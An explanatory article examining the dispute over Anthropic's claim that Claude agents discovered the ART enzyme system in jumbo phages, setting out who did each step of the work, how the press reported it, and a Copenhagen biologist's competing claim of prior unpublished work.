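# Who discovered the ART enzyme system? The dispute over crediting Anthropic's Claude agents

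## What Anthropic announced and how the dispute began

ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases, is a group of genes and repeated DNA in the genomes of certain viruses that infect bacteria. Nobody yet knows what it does, including Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude family of AI models. Anthropic announced ART on 23 September 2026 and said that Claude had discovered it with little human help. Within days, biologists were disputing this. Some thought an unexplained pattern in DNA was too little to call a discovery, and Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years.

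### Phages, reverse transcriptases and CRISPR

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. Its genetic material enters a bacterial cell, which then produces more phages. ART occurs in "jumbo" phages, whose genomes are more than 200,000 DNA letters long, several times the usual size.

Cells ordinarily copy DNA into RNA. A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that does the reverse, copying RNA into DNA. HIV needs one to establish itself in human cells, and laboratories routinely use them to turn fragile RNA into DNA that they can sequence. Bacteria also have reverse transcriptases, some of which protect the cell against phages. GEN, a biotechnology news magazine, explained in 2024 that these work by making DNA, whereas the better-known bacterial defences destroy the invader's DNA. ART's enzymes belong to the phage, so the bacterial examples are only a loose guide to what they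 might do.

A repeat array is a run of similar DNA units one after another. The best-known ones belong to CRISPR, a bacterial defence system. A CRISPR array has, between its repeats, short stretches of DNA that the bacterium's ancestors took from phages. The cell copies the array into RNA and cuts the copy into pieces called guides, each of which binds to phage material with a matching sequence. The match sets off a Cas enzyme, which often cuts the invading material. SciTechDaily describes all six types of CRISPR system as working in roughly this way. Since the guide determines where the enzyme acts, a biologist can choose the place by supplying a different guide. Biologists call such a system programmable, and this property turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool.

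On the day of the announcement, Constantin (2026) described ART's three parts in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*: a reverse transcriptase gene, a partner gene beside it, and an array of between 3 and 21 evenly spaced repeats. ART resembles CRISPR in layout, but none of its arrays has the cas genes that accompany a CRISPR array, so whatever ART does, it does without the enzymes that do the cutting in CRISPR.

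### Why biologists search DNA databases

Much of modern biotechnology began with the study of something odd in microbes. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the post that announced ART, opens with three examples. Bacteria use restriction enzymes to cut up viral DNA, and researchers adopted them to splice genes from one organism into another. Taq polymerase, from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring, copies DNA at high temperatures and became the basis of PCR, the standard method of copying DNA for medical tests. Biologists noticed CRISPR as a strange repeat in bacterial DNA before they knew its purpose.

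Today researchers do most of this searching in databases. They sequence the DNA in soil, seawater or a gut sample without growing the organisms first, an approach called metagenomics, and deposit the results. These databases now hold billions of protein sequences and double in size every four years, according to Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the technical paper that Anthropic released with its post. Feng Zhang of MIT, who helped adapt CRISPR for gene editing, told MIT News that his team explores this natural diversity "to find new biological mechanisms" and then puts them to use. In one project the team searched for other programmable systems, starting from the part of the Cas9 protein that holds the RNA guide.

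The usual method is to look for homology, which means having a computer find proteins with sequences similar to one that biologists already understand. The Innovative Genomics Institute in Berkeley credits this method with new gene-editing tools, including smaller ones that are easier to get into cells. The method's weakness is that it finds only proteins that resemble known ones. Yoon and colleagues note more generally that the designer of a computer search decides beforehand which features count. An anomaly outside that list goes unnoticed unless an expert happens to look at the raw sequence, and there are billions of sequences, too many for experts to look at.

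The repeat array in ART, for example, does not code for a protein, so a comparison of proteins will find the enzyme but miss the repeats next to it. An enzyme can therefore be in the databases for years, known and named, without anyone remarking on the DNA around it. This led Anthropic to ask whether a language model reading the DNA could notice some of the things that experts have no time to look for.

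### The announcement of 23 September 2026

Anthropic announced two things at once. One was a life sciences research group, formed in the spring of 2026, with its own laboratory. Human scientists do all the bench work there, and they handle no pathogens that infect people. SEJ's *Anthropic AI Is Teaching Itself Biology. Now It’s Made Its First Discovery* (2026) excerpted an interview in which Eric Kauderer-Abrams, the company's head of life sciences, said Anthropic had "chosen biology and medicine as the primary way" it expects AI to bring benefits.

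The other was ART, the group's first result. Anthropic wrote that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists wrote a brief asking for new reverse transcriptase systems, and about 950 sessions of Claude agents worked through a protein database for most of a day and filed reports. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the result a "Claude-led discovery" and described it as "mostly, though not entirely" Claude's work. The second remark appears in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), a roundup of the coverage, which took it from the technology site TechCrunch. "Claude-led" is a weaker claim than "autonomously", and both descriptions circulated from the start.

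Anthropic claimed that Claude "appears to be the first to notice" the array and the partner gene around the reverse transcriptase, not that it had found a new enzyme. In a passage of the post that Manney (2026) quoted at length in *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed*, the company said that earlier studies had already identified the reverse transcriptase. Its claim was much narrower than the phrase "discovers a novel enzyme system" in the post's title suggests, and a fair part of the later argument was about that difference.

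Anthropic was open about not knowing ART's function. It argued in its post that ART deserved attention because only a handful of known systems share its combination of features, and those systems are all programmable and cut, copy or paste DNA. This resemblance is a reasonable ground for doing experiments, but it is weak evidence about ART itself, because the group has not yet shown that the enzyme is active at all, and Amodei wrote that its "biotechnological utility (if any)" was not yet clear. Zhang, who read the paper before its release and whom Anthropic quoted in the post, gave an endorsement about as strong as the evidence allowed, calling the finding "genuinely intriguing" and saying that it "merits further investigation".

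The paper is a preprint, meaning its authors released it before other scientists had reviewed it for a journal. All six authors work at Anthropic.

### How the coverage unfolded

- 18 September: TechCrunch reported, with Anthropic's confirmation, that the company was running a biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, covered the news the same day for the trade site SiliconANGLE.
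- 23 September: Anthropic published the post and the preprint. Constantin's article for The Next Web, a technology news site, drew on those two documents and appeared that evening.
- 24 to 26 September: the news agencies spread the announcement. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026) is a Reuters story, and The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) comes from Anadolu, the Turkish state agency.
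- 27 September: the New York Times published an article by its science writer Carl Zimmer, who had spoken to Mestre and to other biologists and obtained a statement from Anthropic. The next day the article ran again as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).
- 28 September: MIT Technology Review published an analysis, "When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?". Newsroom America condensed it the same day in *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), and the magazine's Japanese edition ran it as MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026).
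- 29 September: Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, presented the work in Smithsonian Magazine as a major advance, on the ground that the AI had acted "mostly on its own".
- 7 October: Anthropic updated its post, going by the modification date in the Anthropic page's own data.
- 8 October: CNN ran a story of its own, Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The American broadcaster Scripps carried it too, and its stations in Cincinnati and San Diego both put Hunt's text on their websites.
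- 11 October: the reported date on which the preprint went up on bioRxiv, the main public server for biology preprints. Until then readers had to fetch it from Anthropic's own site.
- 16 October: Anadolu returned to the subject in Turkish. Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026) printed the story under a headline about a "stolen scientific discovery".

In September, the Anadolu news agency reported what Anthropic said Claude had found, and three weeks later, in mid-October, it reported Mestre's complaint.

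Many outlets covered the story, but they drew on few original sources. All of them relied on Anthropic's post and preprint for the finding itself. Much of the early coverage of Mestre's side goes back to Zimmer's article. MIT Technology Review credited the New York Times for his account, and Bot Mutiny quoted it from the Irish Times reprint. These repeated reports of Mestre's claim are therefore not independent confirmation of it. Nor do the wire stories of the first few days confirm Anthropic's account, which they repeated before anyone had put it to an outside biologist with a competing claim. Bot Mutiny reviewed the coverage up to 3 October and concluded that none of it settled who found ART first or how Claude came to flag it.

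The biologist Lucas Harrington made a different criticism from Mestre's, one that didn't depend on who first saw the cluster of genes and repeats. In a post that had already gone viral, with an endorsement from the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, he argued that finding a strange cluster is often the easy part, and that the real discovery comes with working out what it does.

The timing did not help Anthropic either, because this was the second such announcement in a month. Earlier in September, OpenAI had said that its agents had solved a million-dollar problem in mathematics, and MIT Technology Review compared the two cases. Critics of the OpenAI announcement also questioned whether the result was the one experts cared about, and a mathematician accused the models of using his work without credit.

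### Four questions under one headline

The Irish Times asked in a headline whether Anthropic's AI had "really" made "a scientific discovery on its own". The headline combines at least three questions, and Mestre's complaint added another. The answers do not depend on each other in the way much of the coverage implied.

Claude agents and humans each did part of the work, which is hard to convey in a headline. People at Anthropic picked the enzyme family, wrote the brief and built the software in which the agents ran. The agents then did the search, and the people did the experiments. Records of the agents' sessions can show who did what.

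Whether the finding was new on 23 September depends on whether other people's unpublished knowledge counts. Anthropic said it was not aware of any earlier published work describing ART. Mestre said his group had been aware of the repeats for more than a year, but the group had not published. Both statements can be true. Science normally gives priority, the credit for being first, to whoever publishes first, even if someone else made the observation earlier.

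Another question is whether Claude made the discovery independently. Mestre's team used Claude in its work and shared unpublished information with it, and he raised the possibility that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic denied that it had trained Claude on any user transcripts. Whether the discovery was independent is a separate question from whether it was new. Claude could have found the array by reading the DNA even if Mestre had found it years earlier, and a finding that appears nowhere in print could have reached a model through someone's private conversations. A literature search would turn up nothing in either case. Evidence about the training data and about how the agents found the repeats would help show whether Claude's discovery was independent.

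The last question is whether this was a discovery at all. Harrington's objection would stand even if Claude had done the whole search unaided, nobody had seen the array before, and no user's data had played any part, because it concerns how much one has to understand about a thing before claiming to have discovered it. Experiments on what ART does could eventually answer the objection, but for now the disagreement is about where to set the standard. MIT Technology Review thought that AI companies had made this harder to discuss by presenting their systems as discoverers in their own right rather than as instruments, like microscopes. The magazine still counted the agents' sifting as real science, because they had cut about 200,000 candidates to a short list that merited study, and it thought it remarkable that a general-purpose chatbot could manage this. But when people ask only whether Claude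 itself made a discovery, the only possible verdicts are "breakthrough or bust".

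## Listing who did each step of the work

Anthropic's scientists did the first and last steps of the work on ART, and Claude agents did the steps in between. The table lists the steps in order. It draws on the preprint by Yoon and colleagues, Anthropic's post and Constantin's account of both, so all of its information originally comes from Anthropic.

| Step | Who did it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
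| Choosing the enzyme family | Anthropic's scientists | Picked reverse transcriptases as a test case |
| Writing the brief | Anthropic's scientists | Asked for new reverse transcriptase systems |
| Building the harness | Anthropic's staff | Wrote the software in which agents plan, run and review tasks |
| Searching | Claude agents | Collected about 200,000 enzyme clusters and scored 3,564 candidate partner families |
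| Noticing the repeats | One Claude agent | Read the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme |
| Comparing with known systems | The same agent | Counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report |
| Choosing among the reports | Anthropic's scientists, from the agents' shortlist | Reviewed 19 reports and pursued ART |
| Experiments | Anthropic's scientists | Did all the bench work |
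| Writing up | Agents and scientists | Agents wrote the 19 reports; six people signed the preprint |

People outside the project also contributed. Biologists around the world sequenced the DNA and deposited it in databases, and earlier researchers had identified the reverse transcriptase itself. Part of the evidence that phages copy the array into RNA comes from previously published data on a *Staphylococcus* phage.

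Anthropic had also trained Claude before the search. Its post describes "a single team working on everything from training Claude in biology" to running experiments, so the group that wrote the brief may also have influenced how much biology Claude knew when it read the brief. This doesn't mean the search was supervised, but the training is a human contribution that "high-level direction" does not cover.

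### What people settled before the search began

Yoon and colleagues chose reverse transcriptases as a test case. They describe the family as widespread and note that some biotechnology already depends on it. They also knew that in bacteria, a reverse transcriptase often works with a partner protein and noncoding RNAs, and that the genes for all of them lie together in the DNA.

ART has much the same arrangement, since the phage copies its array into short RNAs. So by choosing this family, the scientists made it more likely that something like ART would turn up. An agent would have had less reason to read the neighbouring DNA if the enzyme were a kind that usually works alone. But the published literature describes how reverse transcriptases behave, and a model that knows the literature could have worked out without help that the neighbouring DNA was worth checking.

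The agents got a single brief, which Constantin reports as an instruction to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The Express Tribune reports that the scientists wanted "unusual examples" of the enzyme. *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* ("AI agents autonomously discover an unknown enzyme system"), a Chinese newspaper article (张, 2026), reports that they asked for new ones worth attention. In all three versions, the agents had to decide what counted as unusual or worth attention, and none of the versions mentions repeated DNA near the enzymes. The scientists would have done some of the noticing themselves if they had told the agents to watch for these repeats.

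The harness is the software that gives agents their tools, tasks and reviewers. Yoon and colleagues ran many copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets Claude write and run programs. For each task, one agent made a plan and carried it out while a second agent reviewed the work. Agents could also open new tasks as they worked.

It is hard to say how much of the result is due to the harness, and evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe giving groups of agents a scientific topic and telling them to make progress. The two Purdue University researchers had spent months building elaborate tools to guide the agents, but concluded that the tools mostly hindered the work. After they dropped the tools and gave plain instructions, they had results within a day. But they also compare two research systems that ran on the same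 model, Claude Opus 4.8. Experts rejected both of one system's papers, while reviewers rated the other system's papers as highly as accepted conference papers. The systems had different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it is still a reason to credit the ART search to the model and the harness together. Anthropic could separate their contributions by giving the same brief to Claude Code without the extra software.

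The reviewing agents' checks also call for some caution, because a second Claude checking the first is probably a weaker safeguard than a second biologist would be. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which nine AI judges made the same mistakes so often that their nine votes counted for about as much as two independent ones.

### From 1.9 billion protein clusters to 19 reports

The agents started from 1.9 billion protein clusters, which are groups of similar sequences that a database treats as single entries so that searches can skip near-duplicates. They recovered about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, or roughly one in 9,500. This step narrowed the set by far the most, but it was probably also the most routine, because ordinary software can do such a homology search.

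The agents next scored 3,564 candidate partner families, which are groups of similar genes that occur beside reverse transcriptase genes and might work with them. They then filed 19 reports for people to read, and the scientists pursued one.

According to Constantin, ART "came from a side path", when an agent stopped to read the DNA around one odd enzyme. The large search led the agent there, but the scoring of partner families does not seem to have singled out ART. The successive rounds of elimination are a fair description of the agents' work that day, but not of how they found ART.

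Anthropic's post has rounder figures than the preprint, and most of the press used the rounder ones.

| Preprint | Post and press |
|---|---|
| 949 agent sessions | about 950 agents |
| 21.5 hours | 21 hours |
| 215.6 million tokens | 210 million tokens |
| about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters | more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases |
| 3,564 candidate partner families | 3,500 candidate systems |
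| 19 reports | 20 candidates for closer study |

The changes of noun matter more than the rounding, which is harmless and goes up in some rows and down in others. "3,500 candidate systems" sounds like 3,500 possible ARTs, but the agents had scored families of neighbouring genes, most of which may have nothing to do with the enzyme. A reader who sees 20 in one article and 19 in another might also wrongly think that Anthropic had revised its results.

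The most misleading change is from sessions to agents. A session is one run of Claude on one task. 张 writes of about 950 agents working in parallel for 21 hours, and Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes roughly 950 copies of Claude spending 21 hours on the search. The sessions can't all have lasted the whole campaign, because agents were opening new tasks throughout. Multiplying 949 sessions by 21.5 hours therefore overstates the work, giving about 20,400 agent-hours, or more than two years of continuous work.

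The token count allows a rough check. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of a word. The 949 sessions used 215.6 million tokens, an average of 227,000 each. If each session had lasted 21.5 hours, its agent would have processed about three tokens a second, which is very slow for a current model. At a more typical 50 tokens a second, the average session would take about an hour and a quarter, and all of them together about 1,200 hours, with 50 or 60 agents working at any moment. The real total could be much higher or lower than 1,200 hours, since agents also wait for programs to finish and the token count may include text they read as well as text they wrote, but it is unlikely to be anywhere near 20,400 hours.

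The search was also small by the standards of autumn 2026. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in their work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, some 600 times the total for ART. Anthropic instead compares the search with human labour, and says that this kind of genome mining could reduce weeks or months of expert analysis to hours. The company did not base this estimate on timing a team of biologists on the same task.

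### How one agent noticed the repeats

The agent was looking at the raw sequence of As, Cs, Gs and Ts in a phage's DNA, next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. Recul reports that the agent called the DNA "spectacular" in its notes because it could see "by eye" a tandem repeat array, in which the repeated units follow one another along the DNA.

A language model has no eyes, so the phrase means that the agent recognised the pattern from reading the letters, without first running a program to find repeats. Each unit in an ART array is about 200 letters long, so the agent had to connect letters about 200 places apart, across a stretch of between 600 and 4,200 letters.

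Programs that detect tandem repeats have existed for decades, and one of them would probably have found this array. But somebody would first have had to think of running it on this piece of DNA. Yoon and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could do some of the looking that experts otherwise do, and in this one case it did.

After the agent saw the array, it counted the repeats and compared them with the systems biologists already knew. It then searched the literature for earlier descriptions and filed a report proposing ART as a new system for people to review. A good graduate student would have done much the same. These checks turned an odd-looking stretch of DNA into a claim that others could test. According to Constantin, all of this happened within the 21.5 hours in which the agents had no human input.

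In a run of 949 sessions, a single agent's observation led to ART. Several others might have caught the array if that one had missed it, or Anthropic may have been lucky. One run isn't enough to tell how reliably agents would notice it. The company could find out cheaply by running the same brief ten more times and counting how often an agent flags the array.

### The signals inside Claude Mythos 5

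The agents ran on Claude Mythos 5, and Yoon and colleagues have two kinds of evidence about how the model noticed the repeats. One is the session transcripts, which record what each agent read, ran and wrote. A transcript can show that the agent had the raw DNA sequence in front of it and had not run a repeat-finding program. It is less reliable as evidence of what happened inside the model, because language models do not always describe their own reasoning accurately, so an agent writing "by eye" does not prove that it found the pattern by reading the sequence.

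As a language model reads, it computes a very large set of numbers at each point in the text. Researchers can look for combinations of these numbers that become large when the text contains one particular kind of thing and stay small otherwise. Yoon and colleagues report that Mythos 5 has internal signals like this for repeated DNA, and they attribute the agent's recognition of the array to those signals.

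The finding is plausible given how developers train language models. The models learn to predict the next piece of text, and an earlier occurrence of the same passage is one of the best clues to what comes next. Training should therefore make a model sensitive to repetition, and there is no obvious reason for that sensitivity to be limited to English or computer code.

Yoon and colleagues use the word "attributable", which is a claim about cause. A signal could rise whenever repeats are present and still have no effect on what the model writes. To test for cause, researchers can suppress the signal and see whether the model stops mentioning the repeats. They can also strengthen the signal while the model reads ordinary DNA and see whether it reports repeats that are not there. How well the preprint supports the claim depends on whether it includes such experiments.

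Even if the signals were shown to cause the agent's behaviour, they would explain only part of it. Repeated DNA is common and mostly uninteresting, and a signal that responds to repetition in general would respond to the uninteresting cases too. The agent also had to recognise that these repeats were unusual for their location, beside a reverse transcriptase in a phage. The evidence makes it more likely that Claude identified the array from the sequence itself. It does little to explain why Claude thought the array important, and it doesn't indicate whether the model had seen a description of it before.

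### Choosing ART and testing it

The agents finished by filing 19 reports. People then read the reports and decided to pursue ART. This step gets little attention in the coverage, but it can be a large part of the work when a search is easy to run. Gusev and Bernal Neira give an example from mathematics: an AI system went through 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and flagged 212 candidate solutions. Graders looked at 200 of them and found 63 correct but only 13 meaningful, and most of those 13 were rediscoveries.

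Anthropic's scientists had a much easier job because they had 19 reports to consider instead of 212, and the agents had already put ART among the top candidates. But deciding which report justified weeks of lab work still required people who knew the field. If they had picked a different one, the public would probably not have heard of ART in September.

Humans did all the laboratory work, and Anthropic describes Claude's role as computational research and generating hypotheses. The experiments showed that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. Without them, the evidence would have been limited to a pattern in a database and an agent's interpretation of it.

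### "High-level direction" or "orchestrated by experts"

According to Recul's summary of Anthropic's position, the company limits its own involvement to the initial prompt and the later laboratory work, and says that the agents used their own judgement about which candidates looked interesting. This fits everything else the company has published about the 21.5-hour search, but it is incomplete as an account of the whole project because it omits the harness and the choice among the 19 reports. Anthropic's post also describes the company's ambition for the laboratory, a new way of doing biology "in which agents collaborate with humans in every step of the process". The search for ART was less collaborative than this, because people were absent from the middle of it.

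Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, however, said these AI systems "are really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field", according to Recul, which drew on Hunt's story for CNN. He also noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

"Grunt work" is a fair name for most of what the agents did. Collecting 200,000 clusters and scoring thousands of gene families is laborious, and a research group would give it to a computer or a junior member. *MIT Technology Review* also used the term. The summary in *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* says the agents helped with "laboratory grunt work", but they did none in the laboratory. The term is much less apt for spotting an anomaly that nobody had asked them to find, which Yoon and colleagues say surveys need experts to do.

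"Orchestrated" accurately describes the start and finish of the work, but not the search if it means that experts directed the agents as they worked. The number of senior biologists among the authors doesn't establish how much expertise went into the search, because those four people may have put most of their knowledge into the experiments and the writing, which would have needed them however the lead had arisen. The question is whether someone who knew no biology could have written a brief that worked as well.

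A case from mathematics shows that an expert's brief is not always necessary. In August 2026, as Gusev and Bernal Neira recount, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain points of a function all lie on one line. The employee left every mathematical choice to the model. Claude proved that more than 66% of the points lie on the line; the best earlier result was about 42%. But mathematicians can have a computer check a proof line by line, and biologists have no such check for a report about an odd stretch of DNA. Gusev and Bernal Neira think that anyone can now produce this kind of output in theoretical fields, but that "judging it still takes expertise in the field". If the same holds in biology, Finkelstein's experts mattered most after the search.

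Gustavo Sudre, of King's College London, told CNN that he considers the change real. He said an agent took a broad direction and then used its own judgement about what mattered in the data. The agent that found ART treated the array as important, although the published versions of the brief contain no instruction to do so.

Finkelstein and Sudre disagree less than their quotations suggest, because Finkelstein is describing most of the work and Sudre one moment in it. Most of the 949 sessions were probably grunt work, but Sudre's point holds if even one was not. That point would be weaker if the full brief contained hints about repeats, or if repeated runs usually missed the array. Mestre suspects that the search relied on more human direction and prior knowledge than Anthropic's wording implies.

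### How far the word "autonomous" applies

Computers were making discoveries of a kind long before language models. Gusev and Bernal Neira trace the history from 1980s programs that rediscovered physical laws from data. They find that in most cases the machine generates the results, but "people build the loop around it in advance", meaning the cycle of proposing something, testing it and trying again. Their clearest example is Adam, a "robot scientist" of the 2000s that formed hypotheses about yeast genetics, ran the experiments with its own equipment and interpreted the results. Adam arrived at knowledge that no human had given it, but people had designed its model of yeast, its tests and the range of hypotheses it could consider.

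Unlike Claude, Adam did its own experiments. But it could only choose among hypotheses that its designers had made possible, whereas the Claude agent that found ART drew attention to something nobody had listed as a possibility.

Gusev and Bernal Neira also compare recent AI research systems by what people still supply. Every system they looked at had at least one of five things: a problem that people chose, a search space or dataset that people built, a goal that a program can score, a fixed stopping point, or a person who corrects the science along the way. This list is also useful for checking what people supplied in the ART search.

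People chose the problem, which was fairly narrow (one family of enzymes), and the database. The agents worked within a process that others had set up. In their own runs, Gusev and Bernal Neira gave the agents a scope that could be as wide as a whole scientific field and let them search for more papers and tools.

The case is mixed on the goal. The agents scored the partner families, and a program can rank things by score, but no program could have made the judgement that led to ART, which was that the array was worth reporting. The stopping point made little difference because the agent had already found and reported the array when the run ended. No person corrected the science during the search. Other Claude agents did the reviewing, and people became involved only after the reports were finished.

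"Autonomously" is accurate for three consecutive steps in the table: the search, the noticing, and the comparison with known systems. But Anthropic attached the word to "discovered", which most readers will take to cover everything from the question to the result, and people did much of that. The agents had a great deal of freedom in how they pursued a question that someone else had chosen. The word would cover much more of the work if the scientists had asked only for something in biology worth studying and Claude had chosen reverse transcriptases itself.

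## Checking whether the finding was already known

Even if Anthropic described the division of work accurately, its agents could have found something biologists already knew. The enzyme was already in the scientific literature, but nobody has yet pointed to an earlier paper that describes the rest of the system. Mario Rodríguez Mestre says his group in Copenhagen knew about it but had not published.

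### The enzyme, the partner gene and the array

To check whether the finding was already known, it makes more sense to ask what people had described than what data were public. When researchers deposit a phage genome in a public database, they make every gene and repeat in it public. In that sense, all of ART was available before September 2026, but it's possible that nobody had remarked on it.

| Part of ART | Before September 2026 | Anthropic's claim |
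|---|---|---|
| Reverse transcriptase | Earlier studies had identified it | None for the enzyme itself, but the preprint calls the family new |
| Partner gene | Present in the sequence data, with no known published account of its link to the enzyme | Claude appears to be the first to notice it |
| Repeat array | Present in the sequence data, with no known published description | Claude appears to be the first to notice it |
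| All of these as one system | No known published description; Mestre says his group had unpublished work on it | Claude discovered it |

In the passage that Manney reprinted, the post credits the enzyme to earlier studies, while the preprint by Yoon and colleagues calls ART "a novel family" of jumbo-phage reverse transcriptases. Both can be right, despite the slight tension, because biologists can group enzymes from existing catalogues into a new family. But someone who reads only the preprint's abstract could easily think that the enzyme itself was new.

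The partner gene is probably easier to find than the array, because biologists routinely search for genes that repeatedly appear side by side in different genomes. If an earlier survey recorded part of ART without recognising the whole system, that part was more likely the partner gene than the array.

### How ART differs from the closest published systems

Each of ART's features has a counterpart in systems that biologists had already described. The table compares ART with the nearest ones.

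| System | Reverse transcriptase | Repeats | Found mainly in | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrons | Yes | No array; a single noncoding RNA | Bacteria | Defends against phages |
| CRISPR with a reverse transcriptase | Yes | Array in the genome | Bacteria | Defends against invaders and can store pieces copied from RNA |
| DRT10 | Yes | The enzyme makes them as new DNA | Bacteria | Defends against phages |
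| TIGR | No | Array in the genome | Phages | Binds chosen DNA sites and sometimes cuts them |
| ART | Yes | Array in the genome | Jumbo phages | Unknown |

Retrons have the general layout closest to ART's. A retron consists of a reverse transcriptase, a noncoding RNA (one that does not code for a protein) and usually a partner protein, whose genes all lie together. The enzyme copies part of the RNA into DNA. ART has an array of 3 to 21 units in place of the single RNA. A specialist would have been surprised to find so many copies, and to find them in a phage, but not to find a partner gene and noncoding RNA beside a reverse transcriptase.

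Biologists had also seen reverse transcriptases next to repeat arrays. Some bacteria have a reverse transcriptase attached to Cas1, the protein that adds new pieces to a CRISPR array, which lets them store pieces copied from RNA. So finding a reverse transcriptase beside a repeat array was not in itself new in September. ART differs from these bacterial systems in that its arrays have no cas genes and belong to a virus.

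Defence-associated reverse transcriptases, or DRTs, also involve repeats, but in a different way. *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase* describes DRT10, a bacterial system in which a noncoding RNA directs the enzyme to make DNA repeats, much like telomerase, which adds repeats to the ends of chromosomes. The preprint argues that telomerase has a bacterial origin. Another DRT, DRT2, goes around an RNA repeatedly to make one long, repetitive piece of DNA. That DNA acts as a new gene that halts the growth of the infected cell, as GEN reported in its coverage of the work from Samuel Sternberg's laboratory at Columbia University.

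DRT10 and DRT2 make their repeats, whereas ART's repeats are already in the phage's genome, and the phage copies them into RNA. So a paper on either bacterial system is not an earlier description of ART, even though a search for "reverse transcriptase" and "tandem repeats" would find it. The DRTs do suggest testing whether ART's enzyme copies the array's RNAs back into DNA, and examining any DNA it makes.

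They also show that what one of these enzymes does is a poor predictor of what another does. *Antiviral reverse transcriptase–primase synthesizes protein-templated DNA*, a preprint from April 2026, describes DRT7, which combines a reverse transcriptase with a second DNA-making part and uses a protein as its template instead of the RNA that other reverse transcriptases use. This could not have been predicted from the family name, and inferring what ART does from its resemblance to retrons or DRTs would be just as risky.

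TIGR (tandem interspaced guide RNA) is the closest precedent for the array. Feng Zhang's team at MIT reported it in *Science* in February 2025, and the McGovern Institute's *An ancient RNA-guided system could simplify delivery of gene editing therapies* (2025) explains how the team found it. The team searched for proteins resembling part of Cas9, found one called IS110, and searched again from there. The results varied too much for the usual way of building family trees from sequences to work well, so the team used a protein language model to sort them into groups. One group stood out because its genes came with regularly spaced repeats.

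The team found more than 20,000 of these proteins, mostly in phages, and named them Tas. The repeat arrays produce RNA guides that direct the Tas protein to matching DNA. Some Tas proteins cut the DNA there, and the researchers programmed a few to do so in human cells. They were still investigating what TIGR does for the phages.

Biologists could therefore read about phage genes with repeat arrays, and the short RNAs made from those arrays, almost 19 months before Anthropic's announcement. A language model had also helped with the sorting. But Tas proteins are not reverse transcriptases. Zhang's team had also shown that TIGR's RNAs guide a protein to DNA, whereas Yoon and colleagues only suggest that ART's RNAs direct its enzyme.

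This leaves a fairly narrow gap in the published literature, which does not describe a phage reverse transcriptase that has its own repeat array and partner gene but lacks the proteins that normally accompany a CRISPR array.

### What Mestre says his group had found

Mestre has published work in this area. *UG/Abi*, by Mestre, Gao and colleagues, described a large and varied family of bacterial reverse transcriptases with links to defence. "UG" stands for unknown groups, the branch of the family tree to which DRTs belong, and "Abi" for abortive infection, in which an infected cell shuts down or dies before the phage can spread. Mestre, who now disputes the finding, is the first of the paper's ten authors. Feng Zhang, whose endorsement Anthropic printed in its post, is another.

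This record makes Mestre's claim more believable because he was working on these enzymes long before the announcement. But the paper doesn't show that he had found ART, and he has not said that it describes ART. His claim is about his group's unpublished work.

The fullest summary of what Mestre told the New York Times is Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), published on 28 September, before Sabah's October story. Mestre said that his team had worked for four years on the enzyme system and related molecules, and that the system was known before Anthropic's announcement.

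Mestre says his group had been aware of the repeats for more than a year. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) says that the researchers claim to have studied "these same structures" since 2022, which reads as though they had known about the whole system for four years. But someone can work on an enzyme for years before looking at the DNA next to it, and the repeats in that DNA are the main thing that Anthropic says Claude noticed first.

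If Mestre is right about the date, even the shorter period means his group saw the repeats before Anthropic's search began. "More than a year" before late September 2026 means before late September 2025, and Anthropic formed its life sciences group in the spring of 2026.

In October Mestre made the claim more specific in an interview with CNN. Recul's account of the interview says he was completing a doctorate at Copenhagen and had unpublished dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems. He said this work describes the same viral signatures and "is essentially the same finding," and he rejected the idea that two groups had merely studied similar proteins.

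The word "essentially" could allow for some differences between Mestre's drafts and Claude's finding. Neither Anadolu's report nor Recul's mentions the partner gene in connection with Mestre's work. If the drafts describe the enzyme and the repeats but not the partner gene, Mestre could fairly call the finding essentially the same, even though Claude would have added something. Very little of Claude's finding would be new if the drafts also link all the parts into one system.

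### Anthropic's reply and the evidence behind it

Anthropic told the New York Times that it was not aware of any published work that had previously described ART, according to Anadolu. It did not respond to an October email from CNN, according to Recul.

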